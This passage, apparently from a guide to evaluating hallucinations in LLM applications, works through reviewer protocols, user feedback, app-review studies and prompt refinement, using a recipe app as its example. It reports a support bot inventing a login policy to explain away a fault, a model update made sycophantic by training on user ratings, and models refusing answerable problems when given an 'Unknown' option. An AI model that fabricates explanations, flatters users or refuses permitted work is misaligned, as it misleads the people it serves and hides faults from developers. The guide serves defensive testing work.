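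Small counts also make the estimate unstable. It would have been 25 if the reviewers had shared 4 faults instead of 5, and about 17 if they had shared 6. If the flags are genuine and the reviewers independent, 20 is best treated as a likely minimum, because some faults are harder to find than others, which usually lowers the estimate.

### When a model explains the error

A model can suggest where people should look for the remaining faults. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues tried this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (May 2026), using two collections of news summaries that people had already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the original article. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary, gave a reason for their verdict and quoted the first unsupported words they found.

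Two of the paper's authors reread and adjudicated 141 cases where the original label and the two models did not all agree, 41 from one collection and 100 from the other. In 84 of these cases, both models contradicted the original label, and the adjudicators agreed with the models in 70 of them.

The original annotators had probably made some mistakes, though not necessarily many. A person who reads hundreds of summaries will overlook things, and a reader who is given a quoted phrase and a reason knows exactly what to compare with the article.

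But the adjudicators saw the models' reasons before deciding, while the original human label came with no explanation. By the paper's figures, at least one model had flagged an error in 101 of the 141 cases, and the adjudicators found an error in 94 of them. In the other 40, only the original label indicated an error, and the adjudicators found one in 13. The models may have been right most of the time, or the adjudicators may have been inclined to accept an error when given an argument for it, much as the radiologists went along with a suggested category.

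The labelling method may explain part of the result. In the larger collection, a summary counted as inconsistent if any one of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency, so some of those labels may reflect one strict expert rather than an actual error. When both models disagreed with such labels, the adjudicators overturned 21 of 29, compared with 6 of 11 in the other collection, where majority votes decided the labels.

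The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group of adjudicators who judged the same cases without seeing the models' reasons. A stronger test would also include convincing reasons for errors that don't exist. If adjudicators accepted many of those, persuasion would be a serious problem. The study's adjudicators also didn't reread cases where the original label and both models agreed, so errors that all three had missed stayed in the data.

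It makes sense for a development team to have reviewers record a verdict before showing them what the model flagged. Reviewers can still change their minds, but the team will be able to see how often they did and whether the source supported the change.

### Reviewing against a reference

Valjakka and colleagues' annotators followed a protocol that a team could adapt fairly easily. They read the question, identified each specific claim in the answer, read the reference answer, and then checked the claims one at a time. If the reference contradicted a claim, they labelled the answer a hallucination. If the reference didn't settle whether a claim was true, they checked other sources, such as Wikipedia. They could use AI tools to help with fact-checking but could not base a label on those alone.

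Under the protocol, a single false detail was enough to fail an answer. For example, "Paris, founded in 1887" would fail as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", even though Paris is right. An answer could still pass if it included true details that weren't in the reference. The protocol had reviewers apply the same rules to the same sentence, but the study had no comparison group working without it, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the protocol.

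Reviewers of the recipe application need two references, the user's request and food safety guidance. They should open both before reading the recipe, since the mammogram study suggests that it is hard to judge independently after seeing an answer. The team also has to decide in advance when something the user didn't mention counts as a fault. Using an ingredient that isn't on the user's list may be a fault, but a true remark about spinach isn't one just because the user never mentioned spinach.

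The protocol passes vague and evasive answers as long as they contain nothing false, so four accurate paragraphs about buying feta would pass. Reviewers need a separate question about whether the output does what the user asked.

A second reviewer catches some of the faults the first one misses. If each catches a third of the faults, as the physicians did on average, two reviewers whose misses are independent would catch 56% and three would catch 70%. Reviewers who tend to overlook the same faults will catch fewer, which is a reason to choose people with different knowledge. For example, a food safety inspector would reject a mistaken belief about rice that two cooks might share.

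The team can measure how often its reviewers catch faults by mixing in recipes with known faults. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, although with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The planted faults should resemble real ones, because a reviewer who notices whenever chicken has been wrongly added to a recipe may still miss a fault involving rice.

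Expert time is expensive, and most of a recipe doesn't need it. Two non-expert reviewers could compare the ingredients with a list and mark every claim about storage, cooking temperatures or allergies for the expert, even those that look right to them. If they passed on only the claims they doubted, the expert would never see false claims that both reviewers had believed.

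## Complaints, ratings and reviews from users

Once the recipe application is public, thousands of people read its recipes at no cost to the developer, and some of them will find errors that the testers missed. But a faulty recipe produces a useful bug report only if the user notices the fault, cares enough to report it, and gives enough detail for somebody to reproduce it.

Suppose the application gives 10,000 answers and 3% of them are wrong. If users notice 10% of the wrong answers and report 5% of those they notice, the numbers shrink quickly:

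- 300 wrong answers
- 30 noticed
- 1.5 reported, on average

These rates are hypothetical but not unreasonable, since even physicians did poorly at spotting errors in drafted replies. If each wrong answer has the same small chance of leading to a report, the developer has about a 22% chance of receiving no reports.

A low number of complaints therefore can't show that the error rate is low. An application that got only 0.3% of its answers wrong, and whose users noticed every error, would also receive 1.5 reports on average. The developer can't work out the error rate from the reports without knowing how often users notice and report errors. Reading a random sample is much more informative. If 3% of the 10,000 answers were wrong, a reviewer who read 300 of them and recognised every error would find about nine.

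Complaints also distort which faults seem common. Suppose 100 recipes include chicken that the user doesn't have, and 90% of the users who get them notice. Another 300 include the false advice that cooked rice keeps on the counter for three days, and 2% of users notice. If 5% of the people who notice a fault report it, the developer will receive an average of 4.5 reports about chicken and 0.3 about rice. The chicken fault will look 15 times as common, although the rice advice appears three times as often and is more dangerous.

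### How often users react to a bad answer

Chat logs suggest that users usually don't react visibly to a failure. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Users clearly reacted in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

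These failures include much more than hallucinations. In one common type, "the confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer confidently and the user accepts it. In another, "the silent mismatch", the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody mentions it. The most common type was "the walkaway", where the user abruptly stops.

The 79% is probably too high as a measure of how often users stay silent. Most of the conversations consisted of one request and one answer, so they had no later message where the user could complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

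Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

A model assigned the labels. In a trial, when Opus and GPT-5.4 worked from the same summary of a conversation's events, they agreed 94% of the time on whether and how the conversation had failed. When they read the conversations directly, they agreed 86% of the time. However, a mistake in a shared summary could have misled both models.

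Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, probably because code that doesn't run is easy to notice and programmers are used to complaining about it. User complaints will probably be less helpful to the developer of a recipe application.

Even when users react, they often give little detail. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". These users were addressing the chatbot, so their comments may never reach a developer.

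Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability is the most relevant to hallucination, because a user who can't check an answer has no error to report. In a second study, 20 people completed tasks with ChatGPT and with an interface that had six added aids for giving feedback. They gave more and better feedback with the aids. This suggests that developers can get users to report more, although more detailed feedback can still be mistaken.

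### Hallucination complaints in app reviews

Some users complain in public instead. For the largest study of such complaints, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected three million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features. The reviews dated from January 2022 to December 2024 and came from Google's and Apple's app stores. The researchers narrowed them down in three steps:

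1. They kept reviews that contained words such as "chatbot", "generated" or "answer", which left about 350,000.
2. They kept those that also contained phrases suggesting a hallucination, such as "made up" or "makes no sense", which left about 20,000.
3. They selected 1,000 of these, and two researchers read them.

The readers confirmed that 350 of the 1,000 reviews they read, or 35%, clearly reported a hallucination. The paper's main estimate is that about 1.75% of the flagged reviews indicated hallucinations, which is 350 divided by all 20,000 flagged reviews. This calculation assumes that none of the 19,000 reviews nobody read reported a hallucination.

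The right figure for all 20,000 depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000, and the paper describes this in two incompatible ways. In one passage it is a random sample from each category of app, in which case roughly 7,000 of the 20,000 reviews would be expected to report hallucinations. In another, a program scored every review and the researchers took the 1,000 with the highest scores. The unread reviews would then probably contain a smaller share, and the true figure would lie somewhere between 1.75% and 35%. (The paper also reports that 65% of the reviews the program prioritised were genuine, which doesn't fit 350 out of 1,000 either.)

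These percentages don't measure how often the apps hallucinate. Calculating that rate would require the number of answers the apps gave, and an app store only counts reviews. A reviewer who complains about a bad answer might have received a thousand good ones before it, or none.

The study is more useful for what people complained about. The readers sorted the 350 reports into seven categories.

| Category | Example given in the paper | Share of the 350 reports |
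|---|---|---|
| Factual incorrectness | A travel guide named Paris as the capital of England | 38% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant output | A request for a science fiction plot produced a list of farm animals | 25% |
| Fabricated information | A recipe app invented a spice called "solar-salt" | 15% |
| Logical inconsistency | An event was on Saturday, then on Tuesday | Part of the remaining 22% |
| Persona deviation | A professional assistant started using slang and emojis | Part of the remaining 22% |
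| Visual fabrication | An avatar had three hands | Part of the remaining 22% |
| Repetitive output | A chatbot typed "hello" endlessly | Part of the remaining 22% |

The second category includes off-prompt output, so users evidently complain about irrelevant answers as well as false ones. Several other categories, such as slang from a work assistant, wouldn't count as hallucination under most definitions.

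The shares also depend on the search terms, which included "wrong info", "off-topic" and "made up". Reviews that used those words were more likely to enter the sample. A review that read "It told me to leave rice out for three days and I was ill" would contain none of the keywords the paper lists for either filter. It would probably have dropped out at the first step, although it describes the most serious fault in the recipe application.

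Reviews that reported hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting one. The low ratings may well reflect users' anger at hallucinations, but the scoring program also gave extra points to reviews with one or two stars and to strongly negative wording. If the researchers selected the highest-scoring reviews, that selection partly accounts for the low average.

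Reviews look much more favourable when researchers don't search for complaints. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026) studied 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps from Google's store. A language model assigned each review a topic, and was 91% accurate when people checked a sample. Reviews about the AI features averaged 4.2 stars, while those about other matters, such as payment and technical problems, averaged 2.8.

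Among reviews of AI performance, 80% were positive and about 18% reported limitations, including inaccurate answers, poor memory and slow responses. Among reviews of content quality, 21% expressed dissatisfaction, often because the output didn't follow the request. These figures come from hand-coded samples of about 95 reviews per topic, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the difference between 18% and 21% is within the margin of error.

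The 18% is compatible with Massenon and colleagues' 1.75% because the first is a share of reviews about AI performance and covers several kinds of limitation, while the second is a share of reviews that already contained suspicious words. Neither figure measures how many answers were wrong. The high ratings don't show that the answers were right, because reviewers can only lower a rating for errors they noticed.

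An app's overall star rating is even less informative. A recipe app with accurate recipes but an expensive subscription could easily score lower than a free one that gives dangerous advice about rice. *What Users Value and Critique* (Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports that pricing, scanning and recognition failures, and limited language support were among the main complaints in 894,000 reviews that mentioned AI features. It also cites an estimate that only about 35% of app reviews contain anything informative.

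Reviews are still worth reading for leads. If one user writes that the application invented a spice, a tester can ask it for dishes with unusual seasoning and check the output. The review doesn't have to be representative, as long as the tester can reproduce the fault.

### Ratings, menus and observed sessions

Developers can link feedback given inside the application to a particular answer, which is an advantage over app reviews. The simplest form is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which takes a second to use. A sudden rise in thumbs-down after a prompt change is a reason to look at what changed. However, six of the practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues questioned how useful these ratings are. One of them, who worked on a legal research tool, pointed out that a simple rating doesn't show in which of several specific ways an answer went wrong.

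A thumbs-down on a recipe could mean that it contained chicken, that it ignored the request, or that the user dislikes spinach. Some teams therefore add a menu of likely reasons. For the recipe application, it might offer "uses something I don't have", "isn't what I asked for", "seems unsafe or untrue" and "just not to my taste". This separates matters of taste from possible faults and helps the developer decide which recipes to read first. But the menu lists only problems the team anticipated, so it also needs a box for anything else.

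If the user agrees, the application can attach details to the form that the user left out. These are the same details an exploratory tester would record, and they give a developer who receives "this is wrong" a reasonable chance of reproducing the fault.

The timing of the rating request also matters. If the buttons appear under a new recipe, people will mostly rate how appealing it looks, since they haven't cooked it yet. If the application asks the next day, they can report that the rice was still hard. They probably won't report much food poisoning, because someone who feels ill might blame the eggs rather than the recipe, or not open the application.

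Observed sessions can reveal faults that users wouldn't report. In the car test where a user was delighted by what the engineers called a bug, the user would probably have given a good rating. The developers learned about the mismatch only because they watched the user think aloud. They could then ask whether the system had misunderstood the request or they had misunderstood what the user wanted.

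In an observed session for the recipe application, a tester might see someone read "add the chicken", shrug and leave it out. That person noticed the fault but didn't care enough to report it. But these sessions take a lot of time, and a handful of participants are unlikely to encounter a fault that affects one recipe in 200. People may also behave more carefully when somebody is watching.

An expert pilot, in which specialists try the product before its wider release, is better suited to finding faults that ordinary users can't recognise. One interview participant, who worked on AI for a retailer, described showing the product to interior designers for feedback. The team then built a platform on which the designers scored the accuracy of each output. A food safety specialist could score recipes that mention leftovers in the same way. The specialist would be more likely than most users to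 reject the rice advice, but might have little idea whether a tired parent would find the recipe practical.

### Do ratings reward agreeable answers?

There is fairly good evidence that people reward answers for being agreeable or looking well supported, as well as for being correct, so their ratings are not a reliable substitute for a test oracle.

*Sycophancy* is flattery or excessive agreement with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which 1,604 participants sought advice about conflicts with other people. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model that gave them more, and were more willing to use it again. The experiments show that agreement alone can raise a quality rating. They don't show that people would prefer a flattering answer that is factually false, because advice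 about a quarrel seldom has one correct answer.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers flagged conversations that could weaken people's control over their own lives in ways they might later regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The paper acknowledges that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

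*Search Arena* (2025) examined whether users prefer answers whose citations support their claims. Users compared answers from models that search the web, and the researchers checked the cited pages against the claims. Irrelevant citations were positively associated with user preference almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with preference.

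Users were more discerning in *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature. They preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, a mismatch readers can see without opening the sources. People seem to reward accuracy more when they know the subject or can check the answer easily. Neither is true of most users who read the rice advice.

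User ratings can mislead developers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI said the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training. The company considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

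*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI launched a model update because users had evaluated it positively in A/B tests, even though some testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off". In an A/B test, some users receive the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI later withdrew the update. It had made several changes at once and thought each might have contributed to the problem, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It does show that a model can do well in a user trial despite a fault that a few testers have already noticed.

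A team choosing between two versions of a recipe prompt could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose a user writes, "I left the rice out overnight, but it should be fine, right?" With one version, the app agrees and suggests a fried rice recipe. With the other, it tells the user to throw the rice away. The first answer may well get more thumbs-up, so the team should have somebody check the storage advice from both versions before looking at the ratings.

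### Two wrong answers about company policy

Users can more easily discover an error when it costs them money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

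Moffatt booked two flights, applied for the reduced fare and later learned from employees that the airline didn't accept such applications. In February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides couldn't agree on a refund. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02.

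Moffatt had a strong reason to pursue the error and had kept the exact wording, which many users wouldn't have done. Even so, almost three months passed between the conversation and the airline's admission. Air Canada argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

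The decision doesn't establish that a language model hallucinated the answer, though people often cite the case as an example of this. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The answer may have come from an outdated or badly written script.

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that the software logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them contacted support, and an AI support bot called "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The bot had invented the policy, as Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune in *A customer support AI went rogue*.

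The customer posted about the problem on Hacker News and Reddit, the news spread among developers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell then replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. He also said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

The customer had reported a real software fault, and the support bot explained it away with an invented policy. If the customer had believed the email, the company might have missed the fault and never learned that its bot was inventing policies. Developers who use a model to answer complaints should therefore give users a way to reach a person, and should have someone regularly read a random sample of the complaints the model marked as resolved.

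## Refining the prompt to find and reduce errors

When a tester or user finds a bad recipe, the prompt is usually the easiest thing to change. A developer can edit a sentence in a minute and see a new recipe right away. If that recipe looks fine, the developer may be tempted to move on without checking whether the edit has made the answers to other requests worse.

Prompt refinement reduces this risk by treating each edit as a small experiment. Suppose the recipe application has added chicken that the user never listed. The developer then works through five steps:

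1. Save the request, the complete output and the settings.
2. Guess the cause.
3. Change one instruction.
4. Rerun the failing request several times, along with a fixed set of earlier requests.
5. Keep the change if it removes the fault without causing worse ones. Otherwise, restore the old prompt.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes a similar cycle and suggests a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change.

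While looking for the cause, the developer might find that the prompt reads "Suggest a recipe based on the user's ingredients." A cook could easily take "based on" to allow unlisted ingredients, such as chicken. The failure shows that nobody had decided whether recipes may include them.

The developer changes the instruction to "Use only the listed ingredients, plus salt, pepper, oil and water." The recipe no longer includes chicken, but an earlier request for lentils and carrots now produces a thin stew without onion or stock. The team might then allow up to two extra ingredients if the recipe marks them as optional.

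### Requirements missing from the prompt

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, including giving travel advice. Each prompt stated 10 of them, and a script or a model judge checked the outputs against all 20.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did much better on formatting (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. A recipe application will probably number its steps without being told to. It is less likely to add a safety warning that is needed only when the user mentions leftover rice, and a developer who never tests a request involving leftovers won't notice the omission.

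Adding requirements to a prompt can make a model less likely to follow each one. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted, but models also followed others less often without any obvious conflict. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but a new rule may still make them less likely to follow an old one, so it is worth rerunning the earlier requests.

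Developers can also use a prompt optimiser, a program that rewrites prompts automatically. Yang and colleagues tried two existing optimisers, which improved results by an average of 2.8% on two of three tasks and worsened them by 1.1% on the other. Two new versions that checked each requirement separately improved results by an average of 4.8%. One of these chose which requirements to state and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Deleting an instruction that the model follows anyway can therefore be a useful refinement.

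### Faults that a clearer prompt won't fix

Sometimes the prompt is clear and the fault lies elsewhere. A few quick checks can narrow down the cause.

| Possible cause | Quick check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or missing instruction | State the rule plainly and rerun the request | Keep the new rule |
| Code | Read the exact text the application sent to the model | Fix the code that dropped or garbled the input |
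| Retrieval | Paste the right passage into the prompt by hand | Fix the search that should have found it |
| Missing knowledge | Ask the underlying question in about ten different wordings | Supply a reliable source |

To check whether a model lacked the knowledge to answer a question, Kim and colleagues took questions it had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, without adding any information. If at least one version produced the right answer, they concluded that the model had the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. If none did, the knowledge was probably missing or inaccessible. Ten paraphrases classified most questions the same way as 30.

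The experiment used trivia questions and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the questions the models initially got wrong, 62% had wording-dependent errors, which at least one version of the prompt corrected, and 36% had persistent errors, which none did. For the remaining 2%, no version produced a correct answer, but at least one produced a response expressing uncertainty.

The 62% overstates how well rewording works. For the median question in that group, Gemma correctly answered only about 5 of 30 paraphrases and Llama 4 of 30, so a developer's first rewording will probably fail even when a successful one exists. Only methods that brought in outside information corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors, and even then just about 20%.

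A tester who has looked up the correct advice about rice can run this check. If the model gives safe advice with some wordings, a clearer instruction about storage may be enough. If it never does, the developer should put the food safety guidance itself in the prompt.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues also tested the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know." Adding it to the set of instructions cut the share of persistent errors from 36% to 4%, while questions classed as uncertain rose from 2% to 32%. Wording-dependent errors barely changed, from 62% to 64%. The instruction seems to help when the model lacks the knowledge, but not when it has the knowledge and applies it inconsistently.

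Users would probably see a smaller improvement. A question with no correct answers moved to the uncertain group if the model expressed uncertainty in even one of the tested versions, so the model may still have answered it confidently in most of them.

An instruction to abstain also worked well in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), which tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. With the instruction, two models had a hallucination rate of 0% and the third had 6%. The models abstained in 76% to 82% of cases and still scored 94% to 98% for accuracy, so abstaining must have been the right response to most of the test items. A recipe application ought to answer a much larger share of the requests it receives.

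*AbstentionBench* (2025) used a system prompt that instructed models to respond "I don't know" when there was too little evidence for a definite answer. The prompt increased abstention without significantly reducing responses to questions that the models should have answered.

However, giving a model the option to abstain can cause needless refusals. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems whose answer options were "True" and "False". Adding "Unknown" as a third option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, although every problem had a definite answer. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Triangular" had a similar effect. The extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

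When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give about 50%. If the models could solve a share *k* of the problems and guessed on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, and *k* is about a third. By that estimate, roughly a third of the abstentions were needless and the rest were reasonable.

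Some models decline many questions even without an instruction that allows it. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. A team that tells the model it may decline should therefore count needless refusals as well as false answers. Its test set should include plenty of ordinary requests, because an application that answers "I don't know" to those avoids false answers but is useless.

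### Answering only from a source

A developer might supply missing knowledge by giving the model a food safety guide and adding, "Take storage advice only from this guide. If it doesn't cover the food, say so." This is sensible, but other instructions in the prompt can interfere with it.

Commey tested such interference on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models running on a desktop computer. One task was to answer questions from a supplied text and give a citation, and another was to extract data in a strict format, with 30 cases for each task. Commey then added either generic rules or longer guidance that explicitly kept the requirements to answer only from the source and use the required format.

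| Model and task | Original prompt | With generic rules | With task-preserving guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0/30 | 2/30 | 29/30 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4/30 | 22/30 | 25/30 |
| Llama 3, source-based answers | 19/30 | 22/30 | 16/30 |
| Qwen 2.5, source-based answers | 26/30 | 9/30 | 21/30 |

The generic rules that greatly improved Qwen's extraction also lowered its score on source-based answers from 26 to 9. That drop is too large to put down to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (70% to 95% and 17% to 48%) don't overlap. Llama's rise from 19 to 22 could easily be chance. Even with the guidance written to protect source-only answers, both models scored lower on that task, although those drops are also small enough to be chance.

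A failed case was not necessarily a hallucination. The program looked for a citation and certain expected words, so an accurate answer without a citation would fail. Every version included the same basic task prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an instruction to stay within the source helps by itself.

### Short answers and self-checks

Asking the model for short answers seems like an easy way to reduce invention, because they contain fewer claims. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) provides some support for this. It compared concise, neutral and detailed answers to 50 questions, using the same model and retrieved passages each time. On questions with short reference answers, the detailed answers contained more unsupported elaboration.

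But brevity can also remove a necessary correction. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questions, some drawn from satire and other misinformation. With instructions such as "Answer the question briefly", 11 of the models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, and performance dropped by up to 20%. Explaining that a question rests on a false premise takes a sentence or two. For example, if a user asks how long the chicken should rest in a recipe that has no chicken, answering "ten minutes" takes fewer words than pointing out the mistake.

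By contrast, Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that asking large models for brief answers raised their accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. However, Hakim tested this only on 115 problems, selected from 1,485 because larger models had done worse on them than smaller ones, so the result is a poor guide to the effect on other problems. Even within the selected set, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension.

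*BenchOverflow* (2026) found a milder drawback. For several models, a reminder to be concise turned some fully correct answers into partly correct ones but produced few non-answers. Whether brevity helps the recipe application may depend on what the model leaves out. It can probably omit a paragraph about the history of omelettes without harm, but not the advice to refrigerate leftovers.

The evidence for another common instruction, "Check your answer before responding," is weak. Kim and colleagues tested methods that examine an answer after the model has written it, and these corrected a few wording-dependent errors and almost no persistent ones. Those methods are more elaborate than a sentence in a prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about the instruction. But a model that gives the same false advice about rice however a tester phrases the question will probably miss the error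 when it checks its answer. Revision guided by a separate model judge differs because the criticism comes from outside the original answer.

### Changes in wording and model

Developers can't control how users phrase their questions, even when they write the application's instructions. Le Jeune and colleagues presented 17 models with false or controversial claims in different tones, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Ten of the models were significantly worse at rejecting claims when the user sounded confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. A test set for food storage advice should therefore include "I'm sure rice is fine on the counter" as well as a neutral question.

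A model update can also undo a successful refinement. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 using the same prompts. Most results stayed stable or improved, but 22.9% got worse. When a prompt did not state a requirement, compliance fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as for stated requirements. For example, a minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

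Stating an important rule therefore provides some protection, even if the current model follows it without being told. This conflicts with the advice to delete redundant instructions. A reasonable compromise is to delete only the rules that would do little harm if broken, and to keep testing whether the model follows them after an update.

In the Microsoft survey by Nahar and colleagues, 40.4% of respondents reported problems when moving to a different model. One interviewee said the team had to go through everything again after changing the model or prompt. Giskard (2025), the testing company where Le Jeune and colleagues work, reported in December 2025 that newer models were not consistently better at stating facts or challenging false premises.

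### Comparing two prompts

Suppose the team runs an old prompt and a new one on the same 100 requests, and failures drop from 12 to 7. This looks like a clear improvement, and the results for each request give more information than the totals.

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 84 | 4 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 9 | 3 |

The new prompt fixed nine failures and created four. The other 87 requests had the same verdict under both prompts, so they don't help decide which prompt is better.

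If the prompts were equally good, each of the 13 changed verdicts would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of at least nine heads in 13 tosses is 1,093/8,192, or about 13%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives the exact sign test's *p*-value, about 0.27. Equally good prompts would produce a difference at least this lopsided more than a quarter of the time, so the apparent improvement may be chance.

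The new prompt could still be better, and a larger test might show it. If the same proportions held for 300 requests, with 27 failures fixed and 12 created, *p* would be about 0.02. Calculating *p* requires separate counts of failures fixed and created. Fixing five failures and creating none would also reduce the total from 12 to 7, but *p* would be about 0.06.

Outputs vary between runs, so comparing failure rates over several runs of each request gives a more reliable result. The team should also read the new failures. If the nine recipes that the new prompt fixed had merely contained unlisted butter, but one of the four new failures contains walnuts for a user who excluded nuts, the team should reject the new prompt whatever the *p*-value.

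### Overfitting and held-out requests

A developer who keeps editing a prompt until it passes the same 100 requests may overfit it, so that it works mainly on those requests. For example, the instruction "Never say that cooked rice keeps on the counter for three days" could fix every saved rice recipe but still allow "two days", or the same bad advice about pasta. A general rule about refrigerating cooked leftovers is more likely to work on new requests.

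Overfitting can happen even if nobody writes such a narrow rule. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts that all have a true failure rate of 10%. If their failures are independent, the best prompt will typically fail on about six of 100 test requests. The developer would probably choose that prompt and expect a 6% failure rate, but its rate on new requests would still be 10%.

The remedy is to set some requests aside while editing the prompt. Yang and colleagues divided 200 examples for each task into 30 for training, 70 for validation and 100 for the final test. A team refining a prompt by hand could divide its requests similarly, studying failures in the first group, comparing candidate prompts on the second, and finally running the chosen prompt on the third.

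Held-out requests are no longer a fair test once developers have edited the prompt to fix failures on them. Developers can move these requests to the working set, but they then need new ones for the next final test. The new requests should differ from those in the working set in more than wording. If the working set contains "leftover rice" and the held-out set contains "rice from yesterday", a prompt with a rule that covers only rice will pass both.

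### When teams can't turn results into fixes

Even a careful test may leave a team unsure what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The researchers call this the "results-actionability gap".

Some results are too vague to suggest a repair. When a test user found a training chatbot patronising, the team could have changed the chatbot's tone, persona, answer length or whole interaction. Numerical scores can be just as unhelpful. One participant asked what the team would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness in the customer's documents, and the best reply was that the team would monitor trends. Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

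Applications with several components are particularly hard to diagnose because a poor answer might come from the prompt, the model, the document search or the way these work together. One participant said they had to develop a separate set of tests to find a possible cause.

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Plan the evaluation while designing the product.** For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it will detect that failure and what it can adjust. For storage advice in the recipe application, the entry might be "unsafe times; saved requests about leftovers; food safety guide in the prompt".
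- **Keep interpreting results throughout development.** The team keeps a shared log, meets for 30 minutes a week and asks experts to explain why an output is wrong. "The recipe treats rice as if it were bread" gives a developer more to work with than a failing mark.
- **Change one thing at a time.** This is the same rule as in prompt refinement, but the team also applies it to the retrieval, settings and model.

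The proposals draw on earlier research and on practices that some participants found successful. One participant's team reported saving weeks by keeping its evaluation records, but the study did not compare teams that used these remedies with teams that didn't.

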